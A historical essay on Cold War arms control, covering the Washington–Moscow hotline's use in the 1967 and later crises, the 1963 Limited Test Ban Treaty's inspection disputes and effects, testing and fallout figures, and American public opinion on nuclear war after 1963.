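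The next day Johnson used the link to complain about Egypt's false claim that American carrier aircraft had joined the Israeli attacks. Crowds had attacked American missions in Arab countries. In *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, he wrote "you know where our carriers are" and asked Kosygin to correct the Egyptians. Soviet ships had been shadowing the carriers since 2 June and could confirm that none had come within 200 miles of the countries at war. American diplomats had already protested with little effect. After Johnson's message, Moscow questioned its ships, learned that the charge was false and dropped it from the Soviet media. But Kosygin did not tell Johnson, who raised the matter again on 7 June.

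The same message asked Kosygin to support a Security Council resolution for a cease-fire and a withdrawal behind the armistice lines. Kosygin took almost eight hours to answer. Meanwhile, Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, accepted a cease-fire with no withdrawal. Thompson recalled surprise and elation in the White House, where advisers thought Fedorenko had agreed to something Kosygin no longer wanted. They had Johnson write back that evening to hold Moscow to the simpler text, though Thompson thought they would probably have accepted a withdrawal.

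Simon and Simon explain the episode differently. Gromyko had authorised Fedorenko to settle for a simple cease-fire if he could get nothing better. But orders from Moscow came so slowly that a deputy foreign minister telephoned New York on an open line to say new ones were on the way. In both accounts, the Soviet government had trouble communicating with its own ambassador, a problem the hotline could not solve.

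On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast. American carriers sent armed aircraft to protect it, and Moscow might have mistaken them for the start of an intervention. Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* reprints the orders and messages. At 10:15 a.m. a State Department official telephoned the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington. At 11:17 Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft had gone only to investigate. Simon and Simon conclude that Kosygin first heard of the attack from this message, although the Soviet embassy had known for an hour. By 12:20 Kosygin had told Johnson that he had passed the news to Nasser. Thompson considered the exchange a model use of the hotline and said that it made a big impression on the Russians.

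Johnson's message was partly inaccurate. The commander of the US Sixth Fleet had authorised the pilots to use force, including "destruction", if necessary to defend the ship. He had also recalled the aircraft at 10:40, more than half an hour before the message left Washington. It is unclear how much of this Johnson knew. Although the hotline let the two leaders communicate faster, it did not speed up communication between the fleet and the White House.

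The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June, when Israeli forces were advancing into Syria. In the message that reached Johnson at 9:05, Kosygin warned of "a grave catastrophe" and threatened independent action, possibly military, if Israel did not stop within hours. Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure that it included the word "military". In Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, Richard Helms, the CIA director, said he had never heard people speak so quietly in a meeting of that kind.

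Johnson's advisers could not tell whether Moscow was about to intervene or was testing him. They also did not know whether the Israelis were still advancing, since the United States no longer had an embassy in Damascus. Helms tried to find out through friendly governments that still had embassies there. Johnson decided against a threat of his own and sent a calm reply. He also approved McNamara's suggestion to turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, expecting Soviet submarines to report the move. Some historians think this made Moscow back down, but Simon and Simon cite later research showing that the orders went out too late.

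Johnson and Kosygin exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. Kosygin wrote that the Israelis were heading for Damascus. Johnson assured him that Israel had accepted a cease-fire, and asked him to confirm that he had pressed Syria to do the same. Kosygin replied that he had just contacted Damascus. By then the televised Security Council proceedings had shown that Israel considered the cease-fire in effect, and the fighting was dying down.

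The messages kept both men talking until the danger passed, but they never established whether Kosygin had meant his threat. A Soviet intelligence officer in Washington had orders to find out informally how the Americans would respond to an intervention, but he met his American contact for lunch only after the leaders had finished their exchange. Simon and Simon consider this a drawback of fast messages, because leaders may act before slower and sometimes better information arrives.

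### The agreements of 1971

On 30 September 1971 the two governments signed two agreements that had grown out of the SALT talks. One modernised the hotline by adding two satellite circuits, one through the international Intelsat system and one through Soviet Molniya satellites, so that it would no longer depend on a cable across four other countries. The technical annex, which the Federation of American Scientists publishes as *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, kept the original circuits in service until both sides agreed to drop them. The satellite circuits did not begin operating until 1978.

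The other was the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, or Accidents Measures Agreement. Unlike the hotline memorandum, it created a duty to report. PNND, a network of legislators who support nuclear disarmament, summarises the main case it covered as any "accidental, unauthorized, or other unexplained incident involving a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon". If such an incident could create a risk of nuclear war, the two governments had to notify each other immediately. They also had to report unidentified objects detected by their early-warning systems if these created the same risk, and to give advance notice of missile launches that would travel beyond their own territory towards the other country.

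Each government also promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but only as it thought necessary. They would use the hotline for urgent messages "in situations requiring prompt clarification", according to the text quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The agreement has no expiry date.

The duty to report depends heavily on the judgment of the government that has had the accident. It must decide whether a detonation was possible, whether the incident could lead to war, and when it knows enough to say anything. The agreement provides no inspectors to check those decisions and no penalty for silence. If a government accidentally launched a missile towards the other country, it would have a strong reason to report it. After a lesser accident, it might prefer to stay silent to avoid embarrassment or protect military secrets,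 and could argue there had been no risk of war.

The events on the submarine B-59 in 1962 show that a serious incident could fall outside the duty. Even if the agreement had existed then, Moscow could have argued that Savitsky's call for the nuclear torpedo did not qualify because he never fired it. Soviet leaders may not even have known about the call at the time, in which case they could not have reported it.

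The agreement still gave each side a recognised way to explain an accident and a reason to expect an explanation from the other. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. These carry both treaty notifications and ad hoc messages, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023).

### The crises of 1973 and 1979

Simon and Simon write that the leaders did not use the link again for four years after June 1967. They next used it during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, and later uses included one during the Turkish invasion of Cyprus in 1974.

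Both sides used the hotline during the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, but this did not prevent a nuclear alert. On 24 October Brezhnev proposed that the two powers send forces to the Middle East together, and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. He sent this message through Dobrynin, not over the hotline. That night Nixon's advisers put American forces, including nuclear forces, on a higher alert worldwide to warn Moscow. In 1967 Johnson had answered a similar threat with a calm message. The hotline was available both times, but leaders still had to choose between reassurance and a show of force.

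In December 1979 Carter used the hotline to protest to Brezhnev about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had asked for help. Carter publicly rejected this as false, but the Soviet troops stayed. A faster explanation might resolve a dispute after an accident, but it could not resolve this one because the invasion was deliberate.

### Was the link mainly symbolic?

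Some of the evidence from 1967 suggests that the hotline carried messages that were not urgent. By Simon and Simon's account, Kosygin's first message during the Six-Day War would have lost nothing if it had gone through an embassy a few hours later, and his message on the evening of 6 June told Johnson about a cease-fire agreement he already knew of. Kosygin also did not see the link as only for emergencies. When Johnson suggested yearly summits two weeks after the war, Kosygin declined, saying that Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk.

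The hotline seems to have had more practical value in the exchanges of 8 and 10 June. Kosygin learned of the *Liberty* over the hotline before his embassy's report reached him. Two days later he set a deadline of hours, and Johnson's answer was on its way in less than an hour. Slower messages would have left less time to avoid a clash, though it is impossible to know whether they would have led to one. The link's prestige also helped. Moscow had paid little attention to Johnson's diplomats about the charge against American carriers, but investigated it after he complained personally.

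Republicans raised a different objection in their 1964 platform, complaining that Kennedy's administration had opened a hotline "first with a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend". They misunderstood the purpose of the link. The United States needed it most with the country whose missiles could destroy American cities and with which it had the poorest communications. The hotline also gave the Soviet Union no military advantage over American allies.

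The Republicans had a better case if they meant that the superpowers might settle matters without consulting their allies. Simon and Simon share that concern, because a rapid exchange between two leaders leaves little time to consult the countries whose future is at stake. On 10 June 1967, for example, Johnson and Kosygin discussed where Israeli troops would stop and what Syria would accept. But American allies did not regard a direct line to Moscow as a betrayal. France set up its own in 1966, and Britain did so in 1967.

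## The Limited Test Ban Treaty: terms, price and effects

A test ban was harder to verify than the hotline, which needed no inspectors because each government could see whether the other's messages arrived. A state that tested in secret could improve its weapons while its rival kept to the agreement, so before signing anything, the United States and Britain wanted a reliable way to detect violations. They argued with the Soviet Union about this for almost five years. The 1963 treaty avoided the dispute by not banning the tests that were hard to detect.

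### The Geneva plan and the moratorium

In July and August 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a test ban. They studied four ways to detect a distant nuclear explosion: sampling the air for radioactive debris, listening for the sound wave, recording tremors in the ground and picking up the electromagnetic signal. They proposed 170 to 180 control posts on land, ten on ships, and regular aircraft flights, according to the U.S. Department of State's official history, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. Burr and Montford write that the experts expected this network to detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

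The experts did not settle who would work at the posts or who would decide that a suspicious tremor justified a visit. The Soviet Union wanted the host country to provide most of the staff and wanted a veto over inspections. The United States wanted inspections to be as automatic as possible. Both sides made some concessions. The Soviets dropped the veto, and the Western governments accepted that each country would own and run the posts on its territory under international supervision. The plan would also have been expensive. In May 1960 the technical director of the US Air Force's detection service startled senior officials by estimating that 22 posts in the Soviet Union would cost between one and five billion dollars.

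The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958. On 22 August, the day after the experts finished their report, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. All three countries hurried to test in the weeks before the talks, and the Soviets continued until 3 November. After that, none of them tested for almost three years.

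This moratorium was based only on public statements, and each government attached its own conditions. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give notice before testing. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. France had made no promise, and it exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviet government warned in May that French tests might compel it to resume its own. It announced at the end of August that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September.

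A Soviet diplomat told an American colleague a week later that Moscow was reacting to Kennedy's military build-up and to the more advanced American weapons programme. Kennedy ordered underground tests after the third Soviet explosion, and later told his ambassador to the United Nations that the Soviets "had spit in our eye three times". On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, more than 3,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

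The Soviet Union broke the moratorium openly rather than by testing in secret. It announced its decision in advance, and American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost at once. The Geneva network could not have prevented this, because it was meant to expose secret tests.

### Earthquakes, explosions and an error

The main obstacle to a comprehensive ban was the difficulty of telling small underground tests from earthquakes. Hardtack II, a series of American underground tests in late 1958, seemed to show that the problem was worse than the Geneva experts had thought. The Air Force office that monitored foreign tests concluded that explosions were harder to identify, and small earthquakes in the Soviet Union far more common, than earlier estimates suggested.

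The United States gave the new findings to the Soviet delegation in January 1959. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected the Soviets to see them as "a breach of faith", and they refused to reopen the technical questions. In July Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that about 1,715 Soviet tremors a year were as strong as a half-kiloton explosion. He said that unless inspectors visited all of them, they would have a negligible chance of catching a series of tests below five kilotons.

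Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, raised another worry. He calculated that a large underground cavity would muffle an explosion. In theory, a 100-kiloton test could register on instruments abroad as only half a kiloton. The theory stood up to scrutiny, but even a ten-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres. John McCloy, an adviser to Dulles's successor, thought the difficulties of digging such a hole were almost insurmountable.

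Some of the alarm of 1959 arose because the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists had challenged the figures, and even some Air Force scientists doubted them, but the work was so classified that nobody found the error for several years. In 1962 Project Vela, a Pentagon research programme on detecting nuclear tests, reported that far fewer Soviet tremors could be confused with explosions than previously estimated. Moscow took this as proof that inspections were unnecessary. Kennedy's advisers still wanted them, though they could now accept fewer.

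### How many inspections were enough?

In 1959 American officials discussed 100 inspections a year. In May 1960 they chose instead to have inspectors visit 20% of the unidentified tremors above magnitude 4.75, or about 20 visits a year. By the spring of 1961 the United States and Britain would accept as few as 12 in a quiet year, and by the end of 1962 they were asking for eight to ten. The U.S. Department of State records that Washington eventually said it could accept seven. In January 1963 Kennedy had privately authorised Foster to settle for five.

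In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested replacing the veto with a fixed annual number of inspection visits, and argued that even a small number would have a "sobering effect" on a government tempted to cheat. The Soviet offer hardly changed after that and never exceeded three visits a year.

The American sampling rule can be used to estimate how likely inspectors were to catch secret tests with these numbers of visits. Twenty visits at a rate of 20% imply about 100 unidentified tremors a year. Suppose that three of the 100 are secret tests and that inspectors choose where to go at random. Twenty visits leave 80 tremors unvisited, and the chance that all three tests are among them is 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98, or about 51%. Inspectors would therefore have a 49% chance of reaching at least one test. With seven visits that chance falls to 20%, and with three it falls to 9%.

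Inspectors could improve on random choice, however, by ruling out tremors that began deeper than anyone could drill and favouring places where intelligence showed digging or unusual traffic. The American statistician John Tukey was already working on ways to choose inspections more effectively in 1959. Depth and intelligence evidence might, for example, reduce the 100 tremors to a shortlist of 20 that included all three tests.

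| Visits a year | Chance of reaching at least one test, choosing at random from 100 tremors | Chance when choosing from a shortlist of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 100% |
| 10 | 27% | 89% |
| 7 | 20% | 75% |
| 3 | 9% | 40% |

Three well-chosen visits would then be almost as useful as 20 random ones. This advantage depends on a good shortlist, since inspectors would miss any test among the tremors they had already dismissed. They would also have to recognise a test site. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought in December 1959 that an inspection had only a "very small" chance of success. If inspectors recognised half the tests they visited, the chance that 20 random visits would expose at least one test would fall from 49% to about 27%.

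Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence", as his acting secretary of state, Christian Herter, explained in March 1959. By that standard, seven visits were clearly better than three, but the difference mattered less than how well the inspectors could choose which tremors to investigate. Negotiators interested only in detection might have offered fewer visits in exchange for better information about each tremor.

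Both governments had other reasons to care about the number of inspections. Conservative senators wanted an ironclad system, and every reduction made it harder for Kennedy to win their votes. Khrushchev had some grounds for thinking that inspectors would be spies, since Eisenhower had also valued inspection as a way to put "qualified observers" inside a closed country. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. A few months before he refused to allow even one more inspection, his security service had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had been passing secrets to the West.

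In November 1962 the Soviet deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, suggested replacing manned posts with "black boxes", sealed seismic stations that would run automatically. Khrushchev soon accepted that foreigners could help manage them. Rusk welcomed evidence about the boxes but doubted that they alone could distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The two sides also disagreed about the size of the area that inspectors could search, who would be on the teams and what kind of tremor would justify a visit. Burr and Montford think these problems would probably have prevented a comprehensive treaty even if the negotiators had agreed on how many inspections to allow.

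### A treaty without inspectors

Explosions in the air, under water and in space are much easier to detect from abroad than underground ones. Wind carries radioactive debris across borders, where aircraft such as Maultsby's U-2 could collect it, and sound waves from a large explosion travel thousands of miles. Tests in deep space were a possible exception. According to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, McNamara recalled that American officers had warned him of Soviet tests behind the moon, an argument he considered outlandish.

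The treaty left out underground tests, so it has no article on verification and set up no control posts or commission to hear complaints. Each state had to rely on its own instruments to detect violations. Two weeks after the signing, American officials were planning new monitoring stations in Scandinavia, East Asia and the southern hemisphere, and satellites to watch for tests in space.

The treaty has only five articles. Each party promises not to test nuclear weapons in the air, in space or under water, not to set off "any other nuclear explosion" there, and not to help anyone else do so. The words "any other" cover explosions for peaceful purposes, which nobody could reliably distinguish from weapon tests. The US Atomic Energy Commission had hoped for an exception for peaceful explosions, partly because it wanted to use nuclear explosives to dig a new Panama Canal. Khrushchev thought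 world opinion would not understand such an exception.

The treaty permits underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain declared in the preamble that they wanted to end all nuclear tests "for all time", but they set no deadline. Any state may join. The parties can amend the text by a majority that includes all three of these governments, so each of the three has a veto. Six countries used the amendment procedure in 1988 to propose turning the treaty into a comprehensive ban. The parties held a conference in January 1991, where the United States made clear that it would block the change.

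The treaty lasts indefinitely, but a party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have endangered its supreme interests. Kennedy needed a right of withdrawal to win over the Senate, mainly so that the United States could leave if China carried out a large series of tests. Harriman arrived in Moscow with a draft that named nuclear explosions as the reason for leaving. Gromyko rejected it, perhaps because it would have looked as if Washington was pressing Moscow to do something about China. The Americans thought a vaguer Soviet draft made leaving look too easy. The final wording avoided the word "explosions" but still tied withdrawal to the treaty's subject. Each state judges for itself whether the condition has been met.

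### The price of ratification

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and Burr and Montford judge that public opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have doomed his chances. In April 1963 the Chiefs had told McNamara that the United States could keep its superiority in nuclear technology only through "an energetic test program in all environments".

The Chiefs completed their assessment on 12 August, a week after the signing. They believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in testing very large weapons, and they feared that "euphoria in the world" would make the West less vigilant. But they also expected the treaty to deepen the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing and to make international politics more stable. They supported it on four conditions, known as safeguards:

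- an "aggressive" programme of underground tests;
- strong weapons laboratories, so that nuclear technology kept advancing;
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere if national security required it;
- better equipment for monitoring other countries' nuclear activities.

Kaysen later called this a "high price". The readiness programme was one part of that price. Under it, the Atomic Energy Commission and its successors kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff available in Nevada, in Hawaii and on Johnston Island in the Pacific until Congress ended the programme in 1993. By then it had cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion, and no president had used it to resume atmospheric tests.

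The physicist Edward Teller, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, opposed the treaty. Because it allowed underground tests, his longstanding argument that the Soviets could hide them did not apply, and his case against it depended on the value of testing in the atmosphere. In October 1961 he and the Air Force's scientific advisers had strongly supported atmospheric tests and suggested considering weapons of up to 1,000 megatons. Rusk complained in June 1963 that Teller was not "talking as a technical man" when he discussed a test ban.

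Critics of a ban had a more serious argument about missile defence. In December 1961 American and British experts advised Kennedy that if only the Soviets tested in the atmosphere, they could gain an overall advantage within two or three years, especially in weapons for shooting down missiles. The treaty removed the danger of one-sided Soviet testing because it stopped both sides from testing in the atmosphere. State Department and intelligence analysts had concluded in April 1962 that the Soviets could defend only a few key centres such as Moscow, and that American missiles could get through with decoys.

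Kennedy presented the treaty to the public on 26 July as a small step that would reduce tension, end the fallout from the signatories' tests, help slow the spread of nuclear weapons and strengthen American security. He also lobbied doubtful Republicans. After almost three weeks of debate, the Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the two-thirds majority required. Safeguards as generous as these may still have been necessary, because the Chiefs had already given their support when the Senate voted, and nobody knows how many senators would have opposed the treaty if the Chiefs had.

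### Testing before and after 1963

The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for limits on weapons, publishes yearly counts of nuclear tests, covering every environment.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
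| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 178 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 50 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 60 |
| 1965 | 38 | 14 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 58 |

Before the moratorium, the nuclear powers tested mostly in the atmosphere. Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests from 1953 to 1958, while the Association counts 262 tests in total for those years. After the treaty came into force, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested only underground, conducting 56 tests between them in 1964 and 53 in 1965.

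The table also shows that the two superpowers had stopped testing in the atmosphere before they signed. The last American atmospheric test was in 1962 (Newsmax's *State Dept*, 2026), and the Soviet Union did not test at all in 1963. The treaty probably helped this halt to last, but did not cause it. Both countries had also stopped testing in 1958, but were testing again within three years. That moratorium covered all tests, so a government had to break it to test a new weapon, whereas the treaty allowed underground tests.

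Both superpowers did so on a large scale. The United States tested more often in 1964 than in any year before 1958. The Association's figures add up to 221 Soviet tests by the end of 1962. Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Testing Chronology* gives a Soviet total of 715, of which 496 were underground. Together, these figures imply that the Soviet Union conducted 494 tests after the treaty, more than twice as many as before it, and that only about two of its underground tests preceded the treaty.

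### Fallout

According to *Testing Nuclear Weapons*, a page on the French educational website La Radioactivité, nuclear tests have exposed humanity to its largest collective dose of uncontrolled radiation. The amount of radioactive material in the atmosphere fell substantially after 1963. Some of this decline would have followed the halt in testing at the end of 1962 even without the treaty, but new atmospheric tests would have reversed it.

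It is harder to say how many lives this saved. A study by two US government health agencies, completed in 2001, tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. This estimate doesn't measure how many deaths the treaty prevented, but it suggests that decades more of such testing would have killed many people.

Some contamination continued after the ban because many underground tests leaked radioactive material into the air, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. If the material crossed a border, the test broke the treaty. But the treaty provided no court or inspectors to deal with breaches, so other governments could do little except protest.

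### France and China

France and China refused to sign. France had said since the 1950s that it would keep testing until the nuclear powers agreed to disarm. Kennedy tried to change de Gaulle's mind by offering to explore "alternatives" that might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, which implied American help with weapon design. De Gaulle replied that no government would give such help without restricting how France could use its weapons, and that such restrictions were incompatible with sovereignty.

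China considered the treaty hypocritical, because the superpowers had finished hundreds of atmospheric tests before asking others to refrain. It exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere on 16 October 1964. In February 1963 analysts at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had suggested that a test ban might pressure China and France to stop testing early. Instead, France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. France conducted about 50 atmospheric tests, most in the South Pacific. Burr and Montford count 23 for China, while Atomic Archive's totals imply 21.

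These refusals weakened the treaty more as a barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons than as a health measure. According to the United Nations, the United States and the Soviet Union had each conducted more than 200 atmospheric tests, so the countries that stopped had produced most of the fallout. But the treaty did not keep China from getting the bomb, and some of Kennedy's advisers had recognised that a new nuclear state could develop weapons through underground tests alone. India signed the treaty in August 1963 and later acquired nuclear weapons without breaking it.

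### Was the bargain worth it?

Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty did nothing to slow American and Soviet weapons development and moved testing underground. They add that it weakened public pressure for a comprehensive ban by removing the most visible part of the arms race. Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant public-health success but say that it made underground tests routine.

Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of inspections by 15 July 1963, so the likely alternative to the treaty was no treaty, with tests continuing in every environment. The Joint Chiefs had argued for such a testing programme in April. Compared with that, the treaty gave people cleaner air with little disadvantage to them, and the number of later underground tests does not show that it did more harm than good.

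The criticism is more convincing about the years that followed. By accepting the safeguards, Kennedy gave the Chiefs and the laboratories a strong claim to continued testing, which they could use against any president who wanted a comprehensive ban. The public also had less reason to demand one. States did not adopt such a treaty until 1996, and it is still not in force. As of September 2026, nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it had not done so, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). But inspection was a real obstacle in the 1960s, and it is impossible to know whether more public anger would have overcome it.

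### The Threshold Test Ban of 1974

The next limit on testing came on 3 July 1974, when Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests, usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It prohibited underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

The idea dated from December 1959, when Brown suggested combining an atmospheric ban with an underground limit of about 100 or 150 kilotons. The much stricter American proposal of February 1960 would have banned underground tests above magnitude 4.75, equivalent to about 20 kilotons, because seismologists thought they could monitor explosions of that size adequately. The 1974 limit was more than seven times as high and let both countries carry out most of the tests they wanted.

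The high threshold avoided the old dispute about distinguishing explosions from earthquakes, since instruments abroad could easily identify an explosion of 150 kilotons. Measuring its size was harder. Project Vela had found that the strength of the signal depended on the surrounding rock, so an explosion just over the limit in one place could produce the same tremor as a smaller one elsewhere. The two governments agreed to exchange information about the geology of their test sites and the size of selected explosions, so that each side could calibrate its instruments. But the exchange was to take place only when they ratified the treaty, which they did not do until 1990.

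## Public fear of nuclear war after 1963

After 1963 Americans paid much less attention to nuclear weapons, and groups that had campaigned against testing shrank or disappeared, though polls suggest that people still thought a nuclear war fairly likely. The two superpowers signed most of their agreements when the public was least concerned. If fear of nuclear war produced the agreements of 1963, cooperation should instead have weakened as the fear faded. Almost all of the evidence on public opinion comes from the West, because independent pollsters could not work in the Soviet Union.

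### What people expected and what worried them

*The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) compiles Gallup polls that asked Americans whether they thought the country was likely to enter another world war within five years. In March 1951, during the Korean War, 76% said yes. The figure fell to 19% in August 1959, rose to 53% in September 1961, after the Berlin crisis, and was down to 24% by April 1963. The test ban treaty cannot have caused that last fall, since it was signed four months later. In June 1965, almost two years after the signing, the figure was 34%.

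No national poll measured the expectation of war during the missile crisis itself. The closest substitute is a study by the National Opinion Research Center, which interviewed 547 people in two Illinois communities between 27 October and 4 November 1962. In the study, 65% had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the previous week, compared with 28% that spring. Yet only 4% had done anything to protect themselves, and more people thought the Cuban situation had reduced the chance of war (45%) than increased it (28%). These results do not fit the common picture of a terrified public, although many people probably answered after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles, and two communities cannot represent the whole country.

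Public opinion is harder to follow after 1963 because pollsters lost interest in the subject. Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, counted about 200 times since 1944 that pollsters had asked Americans about a future world war, only a few of them after 1963. In one of these later polls, in the spring of 1976, 43% expected the United States to fight a world war within ten years. More people say yes to a ten-year question than to a five-year one, so this result does not show that fear had grown since 1963, but it suggests that many people still thought the danger was real.

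Two broader reviews also found that beliefs about nuclear war changed little. *Some Issues in Emergency Management* (Nehnevajsa, 1987) used an index of how likely Americans thought nuclear war was, which stayed between 0.415 and 0.469 in six surveys over 24 years. Nehnevajsa was writing for the federal civil defence agency, which had an interest in showing that people took the threat seriously. But *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies for a medical symposium, also found little change over four decades. The main exception was that people had become more pessimistic about surviving. About 40% rated their own chances as poor in the 1950s, compared with about 70% by the early 1980s.

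The importance people gave to nuclear war changed much more. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 64% of Americans called war, especially nuclear war, the nation's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1965. When Gallup asked for the "two or three most important problems" in 1969, 63% of respondents named Vietnam and 2% named the danger of nuclear war.

The fall from 64% to 16% is probably exaggerated. Boyer took his figures from two different publications, and the 64% does not fit the answers to Gallup's usual question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing the country today?" In 1960, all foreign problems together made up 46% to 60% of those answers. In November 1962, just after the crisis, only about 24% named the threat of war, while another 31% named Cuba. The share naming the threat of war still fell sharply, from about 24% to 2% in seven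 years.

These findings are compatible because people can believe in a danger without thinking about it often. Fiske found that most Americans seldom worried about nuclear war, although they expected to die if it happened.

### Why the protests faded

According to Boyer, the number of articles on nuclear weapons in American periodicals climbed from 1954 and dropped steeply after 1963, though he gives no counts. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. The decline came later in some countries. About half a million people in 20 countries joined antinuclear marches in 1964, up from roughly 200,000 in 13 countries in the spring of 1962.

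One explanation is that the test ban removed the harm that had brought people onto the streets, though not the weapons. The American stockpile grew until 1967, when it reached about 31,000 warheads, and the Soviet one was still growing in 1979. Parents could worry about radioactive strontium in milk, but underground tests and missiles in silos did not affect daily life. Boyer calls this a "loss of immediacy". He cites a 1970 experiment in which University of Missouri sociologists showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and found them more strongly opposed to nuclear war immediately afterwards. The experiment supports the idea that vivid harm moves people, but it does not show how long the effect lasts.

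The treaty may also have persuaded people that governments were dealing with the problem. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* says that activists were exhausted and that many of them, like the general public, took the treaty and the later easing of tension as the end of the nuclear crisis. Polls give little support to this claim about the public. In December 1962, 61% of Americans thought a peaceful settlement with the Soviet Union was possible, compared with 44% in August 1963, within two weeks of the signing. Gallup had changed the wording slightly, but the treaty clearly did not produce a surge of hope.

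The main rival explanation is the Vietnam War, which displaced nuclear weapons as SANE's main concern. When SANE's board met in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons shared item 9 on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. The board decided that Vietnam had to come first until the war ended. In 1967 Cousins and the executive director, Donald Keys, resigned over SANE's ties to more radical opponents of the war. Two years later the organisation dropped "Nuclear" from its full name, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy.

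However, Vietnam cannot explain the start of the decline. Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wrote in January 1964 that Americans had turned to other things, and the Student Peace Union collapsed that spring. The United States did not greatly expand the war until February 1965. A few activists had turned to Vietnam before then, including a student group at the University of Wisconsin that dropped the arms race for a Vietnam rally in the autumn of 1963. The war also cannot explain why people remained indifferent after it ended in 1975. Cousins wrote in 1976 that hardly anyone still talked about nuclear stockpiles as the world's chief problem.

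The movement also had internal problems. In 1960 SANE barred communists from membership after a senator accused it of harbouring them, which drove many students away. The radicals who led campus protest later in the decade regarded SANE as timid and elitist. Their largest organisation, Students for a Democratic Society, also believed that Washington's managers were rational enough to avoid a nuclear war. In Japan, according to *The Power of Protest*, the movement split in 1965 because one faction followed the Communist Party's line and others wanted to criticise every nuclear power equally.

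Mueller's simpler explanation is that people felt safer because the superpowers quarrelled less openly. He compared 160 poll results from 1947 to 1963 with measures of hostile and friendly behaviour taken from the front page of the New York Times. The expectation of war rose with hostile news and fell with friendly news. Americans also began to worry more about China than about the Soviet Union. In 1961, 49% thought the Soviet Union would be the greater threat to world peace by 1970, and 32% chose China. By the end of 1964, 20% chose the Soviet Union and 59% chose China.

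The test ban therefore best explains why the campaign against testing ended, since the campaigners had won most of what they wanted. The Vietnam War then drew the people and attention that might have gone into a new campaign against the weapons themselves.

### Agreements while the public looked away

The table lists the main arms control and security agreements that both superpowers signed, alongside the available poll results, taken from Smith, Boyer, Mueller and Nehnevajsa. "Troubled" is the share of Americans who told Gallup that the coming year would bring "much international discord". This is a broader worry than nuclear war, but Gallup asked about it more regularly in the 1970s.

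| Year | Agreements | American opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hotline; Limited Test Ban Treaty | 24% expect a world war within five years (April) |
| 1964 | None | No comparable poll |
| 1965 | None | 34% expect a world war within five years (June); 82% expect a troubled 1966 |
| 1966 | None | 21% expect a world war within a year (March) |
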